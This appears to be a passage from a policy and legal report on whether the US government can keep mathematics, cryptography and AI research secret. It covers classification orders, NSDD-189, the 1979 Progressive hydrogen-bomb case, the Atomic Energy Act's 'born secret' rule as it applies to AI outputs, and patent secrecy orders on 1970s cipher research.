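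Andreessen and Horowitz were campaigning against Biden's AI policy when they reported the remark, and no recording or notes of it have become public. An official could still plausibly have said something like it in an argument. Biden's 2023 order did not classify any mathematics, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The story returned in 2026, during a dispute between the Trump administration and Anthropic over military use of the company's models. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Two days later David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied "True" to the clip of Andreessen and added that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic. MRC Free Speech America's *Trump AI Czar Sacks Blasts Biden Ties* (2026), from a conservative campaign group, reported nearly 60 million views for the post. It quotes Andreessen on start-ups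 and government control, but not on mathematics. Sacks had not worked for Biden, so his agreement is not evidence of what Biden's officials said.

After the June restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, critics used the story against Andreessen and Horowitz, who had told it. Techdirt argued in an openly hostile opinion piece that the two had kept quiet about restrictions harsher than those they had feared from Biden. The point about consistency is fair, but the June restrictions applied to finished models and did not make any mathematics secret.

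### What an official needs in order to classify something

The rules for classifying information are in *Executive Order 13526*, which Barack Obama signed on 29 December 2009. Trump's first administration and Biden's both kept it. *Exemption 1*, an undated guide from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press to the law on public access to government records, describes it as the current order, but does not show whether it was still in force unchanged in December 2026. A president can replace or amend it without asking Congress.

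Under the order, an official may classify information only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The official has original classification authority, which comes from the president, directly or through written delegation.
2. The US government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it.
3. The information concerns one of eight listed subjects.
4. The official determines that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

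Suppose a university mathematician with no government funding finds a training method that halves the computing power needed to build an advanced AI model. An official could not classify the method under the order, because the government does not own it, did not pay for it and does not control it. The order defines control as the power of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it, and no agency originated this method. The other conditions could be met. An official with the right authority would be easy to find, and the listed subjects include cryptology and scientific or technological matters relating to national security, which is broad enough to cover a training method. The official could also describe the damage, since a rival state could use the method to build a stronger model with the chips it already has.

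If an NSA mathematician finds the same method on the job, the government has produced the information and the official can classify it. Governments have kept mathematics secret in this way. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, worked out what is essentially the RSA cipher. Britain kept his work secret until 1997, so textbooks left him out until then. The public learned the method only about four years after he found it, because three researchers at MIT discovered it independently and published it in 1977.

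The order also makes it hard to classify an "area of math" all at once, because officials classify particular information and normally mark each document with a level, a reason and a release date. The lowest level, Confidential, requires expected damage to national security. Secret requires serious damage, and Top Secret requires exceptionally grave damage. An official who cannot choose an earlier release date must normally set one ten years ahead, but may choose up to 25 years if the information is sensitive enough. A cipher weakness classified in December 2026 for the usual ten years would stay secret until December 2036, after the 2035 deadline for converting most federal systems to post-quantum encryption.

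Some limits on classification bear directly on Andreessen's story. Officials may not classify information to restrain competition, which would rule out using secrecy to protect two or three favoured AI companies. They must also leave information unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy. This second rule is weak, because the order expressly provides that it creates no right a court can enforce.

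The comparison with nuclear physics omits the Atomic Energy Act, which covers nuclear information regardless of who produces it. Congress has passed no equivalent law for mathematics. A president could remove the ownership condition from the classification order at any time, but an executive order mainly directs the executive branch. The president would need authority from a statute or the Constitution to impose secrecy on a mathematician with no government ties, and the mathematician could challenge the restriction on free speech grounds.

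### Basic research and the 1985 directive

Executive Order 13526 also forbids officials from classifying "basic scientific research information not clearly related to the national security". This protects most mathematics, but it protects codebreaking research only weakly, because an official can easily argue that a faster way to break ciphers is clearly related to national security. The protection is least certain for results whose uses nobody has yet worked out. A theorem about lattices, for example, may begin as pure geometry and later prove useful for codebreaking.

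The broader protection is National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), a policy of openness for fundamental research that Ronald Reagan issued in September 1985. It followed several years of argument over whether Soviet scientists were learning too much from American universities. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, the directive makes classification the means of control. Agencies are supposed to decide whether to classify the work before they award a grant or contract. They may not restrict how researchers conduct or report unclassified fundamental research, except where a statute allows it.

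A mathematician who learns before accepting a grant that the results will be secret can turn it down, instead of working for three years and then losing the chance to publish. However, the directive also instructs agencies to review existing grants periodically for possible classification, so a project that begins in the open may not stay open.

NSDD-189 gives AI companies less protection than its language about open science might suggest. It separates fundamental research from proprietary research and industrial development, whose results companies ordinarily keep to themselves. A training method that a company guards as a trade secret is therefore probably outside the directive's definition of fundamental research. The government still could not classify the method unless it owned or controlled it. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, confirmed in November 2001 that the policy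 remained in force. Like the classification order, it is a presidential policy that a later president can change.

### How private researchers come under secrecy rules

The government most commonly gains the power to classify research by funding it. If an agency hires a company to test a cipher, for example, an official can classify the results because the company produced them for the government. The contract normally specifies which parts of the work are secret. If a contractor or grantee unexpectedly finds something it believes needs classification, under the order it must protect the information and send it promptly to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. Scientists at government laboratories such as Los Alamos are in much the same position, even though many of them work for a contractor that runs the laboratory.

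The government can also restrict what people publish if they have had access to secrets. Someone who receives a security clearance signs an agreement not to disclose classified information, and the duty normally lasts for life. People who see the most closely held intelligence, including much of what the NSA collects, sign a further agreement. They must submit any writing, including fiction, that draws on that intelligence or describes the activities that produce it to the government before they show it to anyone without clearance.

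The Supreme Court upheld an agreement of this kind in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp had worked for the CIA in Vietnam and promised not to publish anything about the agency without its approval. After leaving, he published *Decent Interval*, a critical account of the American withdrawal from Saigon, without submitting it for review. For the purposes of the case, the government conceded that the book contained no classified information. The Court still ruled against Snepp, six to three, holding that he had broken a duty of trust by skipping the review. It ordered that his earnings from the book go to the government and required him to submit future manuscripts.

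The dissenting judges objected that the Court had in effect created a new form of prior restraint (an order that stops speech before publication) without properly weighing the public's interest in the book. Their objection has force because a review can delay or discourage harmless writing even when the reviewers delete nothing. But the ruling does not let an agency censor whatever it dislikes. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), which involved another former CIA officer, a federal appeals court had upheld advance review but said the agency could not use the secrecy agreement to suppress unclassified information.

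A researcher who breaks a secrecy agreement can lose a clearance, a job or the earnings from a book. Criminal punishment depends on other laws, such as section 798 of the federal criminal code, which specifically covers classified information about codes and ciphers. It can apply to people who never signed an agreement, but only if a government agency has already designated the information as restricted for national security reasons.

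### A company team that works with an agency

These rules matter for the small team that the NSA reportedly wanted. According to Cornelißen, the team would have coordinated closely with the agency, which could mean anything from a weekly telephone call to a classified contract. Nobody has published the terms, so it is unclear which rules would have applied.

Suppose a company's AI model finds a shortcut for breaking a widely used cipher. If the company merely tells the NSA, it still owns the result. The NSA can classify its own assessment of how the shortcut would affect military communications, but it cannot classify the company's paper just because it received a copy. The company may voluntarily agree to delay publication, but classification would not require it to.

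If the NSA pays for the work, the company is producing the result for the government, and the agency can classify it. The company would have much the same problem if it signed a contract giving the agency ownership of the findings. Before signing, its lawyers would need to settle whether the contract covered only the requested tests or also anything else the team discovered. A clause on "related cryptographic results" could cover far more mathematics than either side intended.

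The third possibility, which involves no payment, is that the NSA shows the eight researchers the results of its own AI-assisted tests. They would first need clearances. Anything they later wrote that repeated, paraphrased or summarised the classified material would carry the same classification, and they would not need an official's authority to mark it. A researcher who saw a classified attack and thought of an improvement days later might struggle to show that the improvement did not draw on what she had seen.

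The company's other employees would remain free to investigate the same cipher, provided they had not received the secret material. The company therefore has its own reason to keep the team small and separate. If the eight researchers discussed their work freely with 200 colleagues, they could break the law and would make it harder for those colleagues to prove that a later discovery was independent. But separation would also prevent the people who know most about a weakness from warning colleagues who are building products that depend on the cipher.

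A cleared researcher who thinks a result should not be secret can challenge its classification inside the government and appeal to a panel of officials from several agencies. The order requires agencies to protect challengers from retaliation. This procedure does not cover documents that a secrecy agreement requires the author to submit for prepublication review, so a researcher who wants to publish such a paper must go through that review and may have to go to court if the agency refuses permission.

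### When the government withholds its own findings

A government can withhold the results of its own tests without using any of these mechanisms. In June 2026, Trump administration officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, is the government's main unit for testing AI models before release. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a republished *Wall Street Journal* report based on unnamed sources, the halt was to last while the administration carried out a new executive order on AI. CAISI continued testing models for the government's own use.

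Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials who gave the instruction. He and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had argued for giving security more weight when testing models. Some colleagues resented his growing influence, and OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's role. Nobody in the report describes a legal challenge, and it is hard to see who could have brought a strong one. The First Amendment limits the government's power to stop people from speaking, but it does not generally require the government to publish what it knows. A superior's instruction was enough, without any official having to show that a report would damage national security.

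Journalists, like anyone else, can request unpublished assessments under the Freedom of Information Act. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the Act lets an agency withhold records that are "in fact properly classified". Other exemptions cover material such as trade secrets and internal deliberations. An agency can even classify a previously undisclosed document after someone requests it, if it considers the document individually and a senior official takes part. A requester can sue, but judges usually give considerable weight to an agency's view of what would harm national security.

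The administration also kept its new testing rules private. The June order allowed officials to classify the process for deciding which models need review, and gave the decision to the director of the NSA. By August the White House had worked out a voluntary framework with the large developers and did not plan to publish it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). The public and much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were, or which "trusted partners" would get early access.

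There is a reasonable case for keeping some of this secret. A published list of the cyberattacks a model can carry out could help attackers choose a model, and a developer that knows the exact test questions can train its model to pass them. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* adds that early access may give the government an advantage in cyber operations that it would want to keep private. The column also points out that nobody approves medicines or tests car safety by secret methods, and that secrecy does little for public confidence in the testers. The arguments for secrecy are much stronger for test questions and attack details than for the thresholds. A small company cannot prepare for a review if it does not know whether its model will need one.

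The CAISI halt removed a source that outsiders could compare with developers' claims, at a time when the government was asking those developers for early access to their strongest models. Developers and universities could still publish their own tests. But if a company says its new model is safe to release and CAISI has found otherwise, the public may now hear only from the company.

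## The hydrogen bomb article and information that is secret from birth, 1979

Nuclear weapons are the one field in which American law does roughly what Andreessen says officials threatened to do to mathematics. Under the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, a physicist may commit a crime by publishing how a hydrogen bomb works, even if he worked it out at home without government money. In 1979 the government used the Act to stop a magazine from printing an article. Within seven months, newspapers had published similar material, and the government had dropped the case before an appeals court could decide whether the Constitution allowed the ban.

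### Restricted Data

The Act calls this information Restricted Data. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) repeats the statutory definition, which covers all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes data that the government has declassified.

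Information belongs to this category from the moment someone produces it, without any official having to put it there, which is why lawyers call it "born secret". The government later considers whether it can release the data without "undue risk to the common defense and security", the test in the U.S. Code's *Control of Information* subchapter. Under the ordinary classification order, an official must be able to identify the damage that disclosure would do. *Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits*, a guide to classification decisions, points out that the Act in effect presumes this damage.

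The Act also drops the condition that the government own or control the information. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of these rules, gives several reasons. Congress had just learned of Soviet spying on atomic research in the United States and Canada, and it doubted that the Espionage Act of 1917 was strong enough. An early draft would have restricted only technical information and left basic science free, but nobody could find a workable way to separate the two. One witness told senators that they run into one another "in indescribable confusion". Congress therefore covered almost everything and let officials release what proved harmless. In 1946 this had little effect on private researchers, because nearly all American nuclear knowledge came from the government's own programme.

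The Act forbids communicating Restricted Data, but not discovering it. Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* section, anyone who communicates it intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. Someone who only has "reason to believe" that the data will be used that way faces up to ten years. Because access requires a security clearance, a physicist could in principle write down a design and then have no right to keep her own notes.

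When the responsible agency judges that someone is about to violate the Act, the Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction, an order forbidding the violation. This power is in a section of the U.S. Code headed "Injunction proceedings".

For three decades officials managed without it. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the nuclear programme, asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s the Commission asked four companies to give up private research on enriching uranium, and they did. These requests resembled the one the NSA reportedly made in 2026, except that a publisher who refused the Commission risked prosecution under a criminal statute.

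The Energy Department, which inherited the Commission's powers over secrecy, has since limited how it applies the Act to private work. Under rules dating from 1998, only the secretary or deputy secretary can determine that privately produced information is Restricted Data, and must do so in writing. The department must then publish a notice, but the Code of Federal Regulations doesn't require it to include any details. A secretary first used this procedure in June 2001, for information about a laser method of separating isotopes. The same regulations presume that new information fitting the definition of Restricted Data is secret until an official has examined it, so a private researcher probably can't treat the lack of a written determination as permission to publish.

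### The article and the government's case

In February 1979, Howard Morland, a freelance writer on energy and nuclear weapons, finished an article describing how a hydrogen bomb works. He wrote it for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. *AI "Born Secret"?*, by Zhang and Henderson, reports that he had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and combined what he learned with other public information. His editor, Erwin Knoll, wanted to show that the country's security did not lie in what he called an "oppressive and ineffective system of secrecy".

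The government learned of the article on 27 February, when the magazine's managing editor sent the Energy Department a copy and asked it to check the technical content for accuracy. Officials concluded that a significant portion was Restricted Data, and on 2 March they offered to help rewrite those passages so that the rest could appear. The magazine replied that it would publish in full unless a court promptly stopped it. The government sued on 8 March, and the next day Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication and set a fuller hearing for later in the month.

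In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979) recorded both sides' arguments. The magazine's lawyers said that any diligent person could find the information, that other nations already had it or could get it, and that the predicted harm was conjecture. The government admitted that some of the material was public but said that the article contained a core that nobody had published. It also argued more broadly that harmless public facts can become dangerous enough to censor once someone has "drawn together, synthesized and collated" them. Bethe, whose own article officials had cut in 1950, gave evidence for the government, saying he did not believe that scientists outside the official weapons programmes knew the concepts in Morland's manuscript.

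### When a court may stop publication

American courts are more suspicious of a prior restraint than of almost any other limit on speech. The leading case is *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state law that let judges shut newspapers they found malicious or scandalous. The Court said there might be an exception for national security, and gave as examples the sailing dates of troop transports and the number and location of soldiers in wartime. An enemy can use that kind of information immediately, without having to build or invent anything.

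The Court returned to the question in 1971, when the Nixon administration tried to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions about Vietnam. The justices ruled for the newspapers by six votes to three. Their joint opinion held only that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying a ban on publication, and each justice wrote separately about what would have met it. Lawyers most often cite the opinion of Justice Potter Stewart, who voted for the newspapers because he could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Only one other justice joined his opinion, so a majority never adopted that standard.

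Stewart's standard is very demanding. The government must prove that the harm is certain, so a risk of even terrible harm is not enough. The harm must also be immediate, and it must not depend on several other people making further decisions first.

### Why Warren thought the article met the test

Warren decided for the government in late March. He reasoned that the Pentagon Papers case was different because those documents were historical, the government had shown little danger from them beyond embarrassment, and no specific statute had forbidden their publication. Congress had, however, banned communicating Restricted Data, and Warren read that ban as covering Morland's magazine article.

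He found that the article contained vital concepts missing from public sources, and that it could help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb by sparing it false starts. He did not think it would let anyone build one in a basement, because a country would still need large, sophisticated industry and capable scientists. Only five countries had the weapon some 26 years after the first American test, which suggested to him that the ideas were hard to find. He also cited French physicists of the late 1930s who had overlooked a seemingly elementary point about chain reactions, a mistake that no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

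Warren based his decision on what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct the mistake. A mistake in allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", which nobody could reverse. He concluded that publishing the technical passages was like publishing troop movements in wartime.

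The comparison is not very convincing. The article could lead to an explosion only if a foreign government decided to build the weapon, spent years doing so and then chose to use it. Warren's wording is also weaker than Stewart's "surely". He found that the article "could" speed up a country's programme, and in his legal conclusions he relied on the "likelihood" of injury, although he stated flatly in one finding that damage would result.

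Reasoning from the disparity of risk also has no obvious stopping point. Suppose an article has a one-in-a-million chance of causing the death of the roughly four billion people alive in 1979. The expected loss is 4,000 lives, which hardly any magazine article could outweigh. A judge who reasons this way would have to block almost any publication whose opponents can describe a path to catastrophe, including much AI research. Stewart's demand for near certainty prevents this. Warren was right that some errors are irreversible, but the calculation also depends on whether an injunction can keep the information secret, and that soon became doubtful.

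Before issuing the injunction, Warren offered both sides mediation by two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge. The Federation of American Scientists had proposed an out-of-court settlement, warning that other technologies, such as genetic engineering, might one day raise the same problem. The parties did not agree to mediation. The injunction covered whatever in the article the energy secretary had designated as Restricted Data, according to *U.S. v. The Progressive*, so a member of the government that had brought the case determined how much the magazine could not print.

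### How the secret came out

The dispute prompted others to look for the same information. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, a government research centre, wrote to Senator John Glenn identifying published sources that revealed the information. The Energy Department classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it anyway, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then set out the secret in a letter to another senator. One newspaper published his letter, and several more threatened to.

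Meanwhile the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction. His written response was classified, and the government did not let the defendants read it, which made it hard for them or anyone else to answer his latest reasons for keeping the injunction.

After the newspapers published, the government gave up. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit closed the case on 1 October 1979 with a single word, "DISMISSED". *The Progressive* printed Morland's article that November.

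By suing, the government also confirmed that the article was substantially accurate, which the managing editor had asked about in February. Warren's published findings confirmed it again. In Bostrom's terms, trying to contain a data hazard created an attention hazard, because a foreign weapons designer who had read a dozen conflicting public accounts could now tell which one had alarmed the Energy Department.

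The ruling is weak precedent because it came from a trial court, whose decisions do not bind other judges, and because a preliminary injunction requires only a finding that the government will probably win. No higher court reviewed it. The Argonne letter also cast doubt on its central factual finding, that the key concepts were missing from public sources. But the case was dismissed without a ruling for the magazine, so the Act stayed in force and it remained unresolved whether a court could lawfully use it against a publisher. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, written in the 2000s, reports no other known case in which the government had sued a private party for refusing to keep Restricted Data secret.

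### When an AI system produces nuclear secrets

AI systems can combine scattered public facts much faster than Morland could. Zhang and Henderson, who work on AI and law at Princeton University, argue that a model giving instructions for a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it drew only on public sources. The instructions probably would be Restricted Data, since the definition does not depend on who or what produced the information. Criminal liability is a harder question because a model is not a legal person. A prosecutor would have to show that the company communicated the information by running the model, or that a user communicated it by passing the answer on.

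The prosecutor would also have to prove intent or "reason to believe". Zhang and Henderson think Warren more or less assumed that the editors had reason to believe once he had found the information harmful. On that reading, a company that has publicly warned that its models may soon help people make nuclear weapons would struggle to deny that it had reason to believe. This would punish developers for being frank about risks. But Energy Department officials had told the editors directly, before the lawsuit, that the article contained Restricted Data. A developer that had received no such notice would have a better defence.

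Zhang and Henderson also distinguish between open and closed models. If a developer releases model weights from which people can extract nuclear secrets, the weights themselves might be Restricted Data, whereas a company that keeps its weights private can filter the model's answers. The statute gives some support to treating weights this way, because it covers any "information involving or incorporating" Restricted Data. But a court would have to decide how reliably a model must produce a secret before its weights count as incorporating it. For example, a reader learns very little from one correct design among 9,999 wrong ones if they can't tell which is correct.

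A developer cannot easily test for this by itself, because its staff don't know which facts are secret, and a tester who obtained a correct answer might break the law by emailing it to a colleague. *Memorandum on Advancing the United States*, a directive that Biden issued in 2024, told the Energy Department to develop AI model tests that could use Restricted Data. Defense Daily's *NNSA Teams Up With AI Company* reports that Anthropic was working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American stockpile, on a tool to flag conversations that could help someone misuse nuclear knowledge. Informal contacts like this suit a handful of large companies, but Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and procedures for smaller ones.

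### Algorithms and codebreaking

The Atomic Energy Act does not cover most AI research. A training algorithm, like a calculus textbook, is not data concerning atomic weapons just because a weapons laboratory could use it. Neither is a method of breaking ciphers, even if some of those ciphers protect nuclear secrets.

The government could still rely on *Near* alone to ask a judge to stop such a paper. Warren wrote that he would have granted the injunction even without a statute, but he did not need to decide that point, so it carries even less weight than the rest of his ruling. Several of the justices who ruled for the newspapers in 1971 had stressed that Congress had not authorised such injunctions.

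Under Stewart's standard, however, a practical attack on RSA-2048 would make a stronger case for restraint than Morland's article did. If the attack ran on ordinary computers, a criminal could begin using it the same day, much as an enemy could use a ship's sailing date. The standard would not justify restraining Anthropic's lattice papers, because their attack is impractical, and it would not normally justify restraining a paper on a new training method, because the harm is indirect.

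Timing is another obstacle. *The Progressive* gave the government nine days to prepare a lawsuit, but a researcher who posts a paper online gives it no advance notice. An injunction against the author achieves little once people have downloaded the paper.

### What Congress would have to write

To create a category like Restricted Data for AI, Congress would have to define the information it covers and apply the ban to people with no government ties. It would have to specify the forbidden act and the state of mind that makes it a crime. It would also have to authorise injunctions and choose an agency to release material that proved harmless.

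Companies would need a lawful way to keep working. The Atomic Energy Commission met this need in 1955 with an Access Permit Program, which let businesses use Restricted Data for civilian purposes. An AI equivalent would require a large share of the industry's engineers to get security clearances, and would probably exclude many foreign engineers.

Defining what is secret would be the hardest part. If the law covered "all data concerning methods that substantially reduce the work of breaking encryption in general use", a practical attack on RSA would clearly be secret. The lattice papers might be, depending on whether a theoretical speed-up counts. OpenAI's disproof of the exponential time hypothesis might become secret once somebody noticed that it helped with codebreaking, but mathematicians would already have been discussing it openly by then. A law about AI methods would be even vaguer,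 since almost any advance in machine learning could help someone build a more powerful system.

The Energy Department's treatment of isotope separation suggests a narrower approach. Research on most new methods stays open until it shows a "reasonable potential" for separating practical quantities of nuclear material. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* says such information becomes secret at "adolescence" rather than at birth. A similar law for cryptography could leave theoretical work unrestricted until an attack was close to practical use. But the discoverer would have to recognise that point and stop sharing the work, and by then colleagues and perhaps a commercial AI service would already have earlier drafts.

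Much of the knowledge is also public already. In 1946 the government had a near monopoly on American nuclear research, whereas companies and universities developed modern AI and published many of its methods. A statute could forbid Americans to repeat what is in those papers, but it could not recall the copies. The Energy Department has accepted this limit for some nuclear information. In 1981 Congress let the department control certain previously declassified information, and the department's regulations exempted documents already widely available, for example in public libraries. Congress could instead adopt the government's argument from 1979 and restrict new combinations of public facts. That would threaten ordinary review articles, which combine published results, and much of what people ask chatbots to do.

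Researchers would also struggle to know what the law required of them. A public notice that identifies the secret idea alerts rivals and enemies, but if the notice reveals nothing, as the Energy Department's notices may, another team working on the same idea has no warning. Requiring "reason to believe" protects a mathematician who honestly sees no danger, but one who suspects her work might be secret cannot safely discuss it with colleagues and may choose another subject.

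*AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung et al., 2021) ranked a born-secret law as the least likely of ten powers that the American government might use over AI. It noted that many legal experts would consider such a law unconstitutional, and it predicted a backlash from researchers. It allowed that the outcome could be different if national security concerns rose substantially, as they arguably had by late 2026. The philosopher Sissela Bok observed in 1982 that the NSA had tried to extend the born-secret idea to cryptography by voluntary agreement with researchers, without going to Congress.

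## Secrecy orders and voluntary review in academic cryptography, 1975 to 1987

When university researchers took up cryptography in the 1970s, no statute made their work automatically secret. The NSA had rarely needed one, because nearly every American who did advanced work on ciphers worked for the government or its contractors. That changed in 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. RSA, the best-known version, followed a year later. Officials who wanted to slow such publications could use patent secrecy orders and some influence over research grants, but otherwise depended on the researchers' goodwill.

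### How a secrecy order works

A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for a public description that would let a skilled reader make the invention. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government keep that description secret, even if the inventor has never had a government contract. Congress based the act on temporary rules from the two world wars (Nestor, 2026, *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*).

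Patent Office staff first screen each application for sensitive subjects, using a list whose current version is secret. The most recent public version, from 1971, includes chemical weapons but also solar generators and inflatable boats. If the commissioner of patents thinks that publishing a private invention might harm national security, he must let the defence agencies inspect the application. If the head of any of these agencies concludes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the commissioner must issue a secrecy order. The U.S. Code section *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* gives him no discretion to weigh the inventor's interests against the agency's opinion.

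A secrecy order forbids disclosure of an invention and holds up its patent. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Secrecy and License to Export* (2026) describes the three types the office issues. The mildest allows ordinary business use but blocks any disclosure that would break export law. Another applies the rules for classified information, and a general order covers the remaining cases. Each order lasts a year, but the defence agency can have it renewed any number of times. An inventor can petition the office to remove an order, but the office forwards the petition to the defence agency for a decision. If the agency refuses, the inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

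An inventor who discloses an invention despite a secrecy order faces up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The office can also declare the invention abandoned, which ends any claim the inventor had against the government. An inventor who obeys can claim compensation once the office would otherwise have granted the patent. If the inventor and the agency cannot agree on an amount, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. However, as the patent attorney Hansen (2026) points out in the video *Your patent sucks*, it is hard to prove the value of something nobody was allowed to sell. Two inventors who sued the Air Force in 2014 settled for $63,000 the following year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*. Nestor quotes a House committee that found in 1980 that the right to compensation "appears more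 illusory than real".

The latest official figures available, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, run to the end of September 2024:

| Fiscal year | Orders in force at year's end | New orders | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 |

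Hansen reports 6,543 secrecy orders in force for 2025 and 18 new ones on private inventors. The Navy and the Air Force requested 281 of the 356 new orders in 2024. The NSA requested two that year and none in the previous four years. Patent examiners' unions said in a 2025 lawsuit that about 50 of 600,000 applications a year usually receive new orders, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025). That figure is too low for 2024, but even 356 orders is about one for every 1,700 applications.

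Secrecy orders on private inventors are the most open to a free speech challenge. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) calls them "constitutionally suspect" because they are prior restraints on people with no government ties. An agency only has to conclude that disclosure would be "detrimental", a far lower standard than the direct, immediate and irreparable damage that Justice Stewart required in the Pentagon Papers case. The government can reply that nobody has to apply for a patent. That reply would be stronger if applicants could find out which subjects might lead to an order, but the Patent Office's form does not list those subjects. Few inventors have raised the free speech challenge in court. Nestor argues that an inventor may lose standing to sue once the government lifts the order.

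### Why the Act misses most mathematics

A mathematician who posts a theorem online without applying for a patent never enters the secrecy-order procedure. She could not patent the theorem anyway, because American law does not allow patents on abstract mathematics. Someone who finds a fast way to factor large numbers might be able to patent a machine that uses the method, but not the mathematics itself.

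The Invention Secrecy Act can do little once an invention has been published, as the case of RSA shows. MIT applied for a patent on an RSA system in December 1977 and received it in 1983. But *Scientific American* had described the method in August 1977, so a secrecy order would have barred the inventors from discussing something that thousands of people already knew.

In the United States, inventors can still generally publish first and apply for a patent within a year without losing their rights. Nestor argues that changes in force since 2013 have widened the exceptions, particularly for disclosures abroad, and so weakened the Act. If an AI company publishes a training method in January and applies for a patent in June, a secrecy order in July cannot undo the publication. A company that prefers to keep the method as a trade secret will not apply at all. The criminal penalty also requires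 knowledge of the order, so it does not cover a rival who independently makes the same discovery without knowing about the order.

Many applications of AI are not patentable, though some AI inventions are. Cohen IP Law Group's *Navigating The 2026 IP Minefield* (2026) describes *Recentive Analytics v. Fox*, a 2025 appeals court decision that denied patent protection to generic techniques applied to new data without a specific technological improvement. A better training algorithm has a stronger claim to a patent than such applications do, so it is also more exposed to a secrecy order.

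Nobody has publicly identified a secrecy order on an AI invention. This is only weak evidence that there are none, because an inventor under an order cannot describe the invention. Fischer and colleagues thought in 2021 that agencies might already have obtained some, but gave no examples. The official figures do not sort orders by technology, so the jump in 2024 is not evidence of secret AI patents.

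### Meyer's letter and the orders of 1978

The first threat to academic cryptographers came in a private letter. In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, planned a symposium at which researchers would present new encryption methods. Joseph Meyer, a member who worked for the NSA but gave only his home address, wrote to warn that the talks might expose the speakers and the society to prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act.

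A lawyer for Stanford examined the legal risk to Hellman's group. Neither the executive order on classification nor the Atomic Energy Act seemed to cover unclassified research on ciphers. Export law could apply, but only if it was read broadly enough that giving a talk to an audience that included foreigners counted as exporting arms. Courts considered a version of this issue in the encryption lawsuits of the 1990s.

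The symposium went ahead. Because of Meyer's letter, faculty advisers presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would stand behind the speakers if the government prosecuted. The government took no action. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, a history written for the National Academies, notes that the NSA's director denied any attempt to suppress academic work. A Senate committee found that Meyer had written the letter on his own initiative.

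The next threat was official and was directed at George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had invented an encryption device. A foundation affiliated with the university applied for a patent on the device in October 1977. Six months later the Patent Office sent Davida a letter imposing a secrecy order and warning that he could go to prison for explaining the device's principles to anyone but federal agents. The letter did not say why the order was imposed, when it would end or whether he could appeal.

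Leaving out the end date probably had a legal basis. An order issued during a national emergency stays in force until six months after the emergency ends, and the emergency President Truman had declared during the Korean War was still formally in effect.

Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle received a similar order for a voice scrambler. They planned to sell it cheaply to the public, so the order threatened their business as well as their freedom to publish. Both cases caused a public outcry. The government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and lifted the one on the scrambler in October.

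The two orders lasted only months, and publicity probably did more to end them than the formal procedure. Davida had his university's support, and both he and Nicolai could attract reporters without describing their inventions. An inventor working alone on a less newsworthy device would have had more trouble getting an order lifted.

### Inman's appeal and the dispute over grants

Bobby Inman, the NSA's director since 1977, responded to the controversy in public, which was unusual for the head of an agency that seldom acknowledged its work. In an interview in 1978 and a speech in early 1979, he asked academics for a dialogue. He thought unrestricted publication could make it harder for the agency to read foreign messages and protect American ones. Congress had not settled who should decide such questions. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had investigated the NSA's part in designing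 a civilian cipher, and its *Unclassified Summary* urged the appropriate committees to clarify the government's role in public cryptology.

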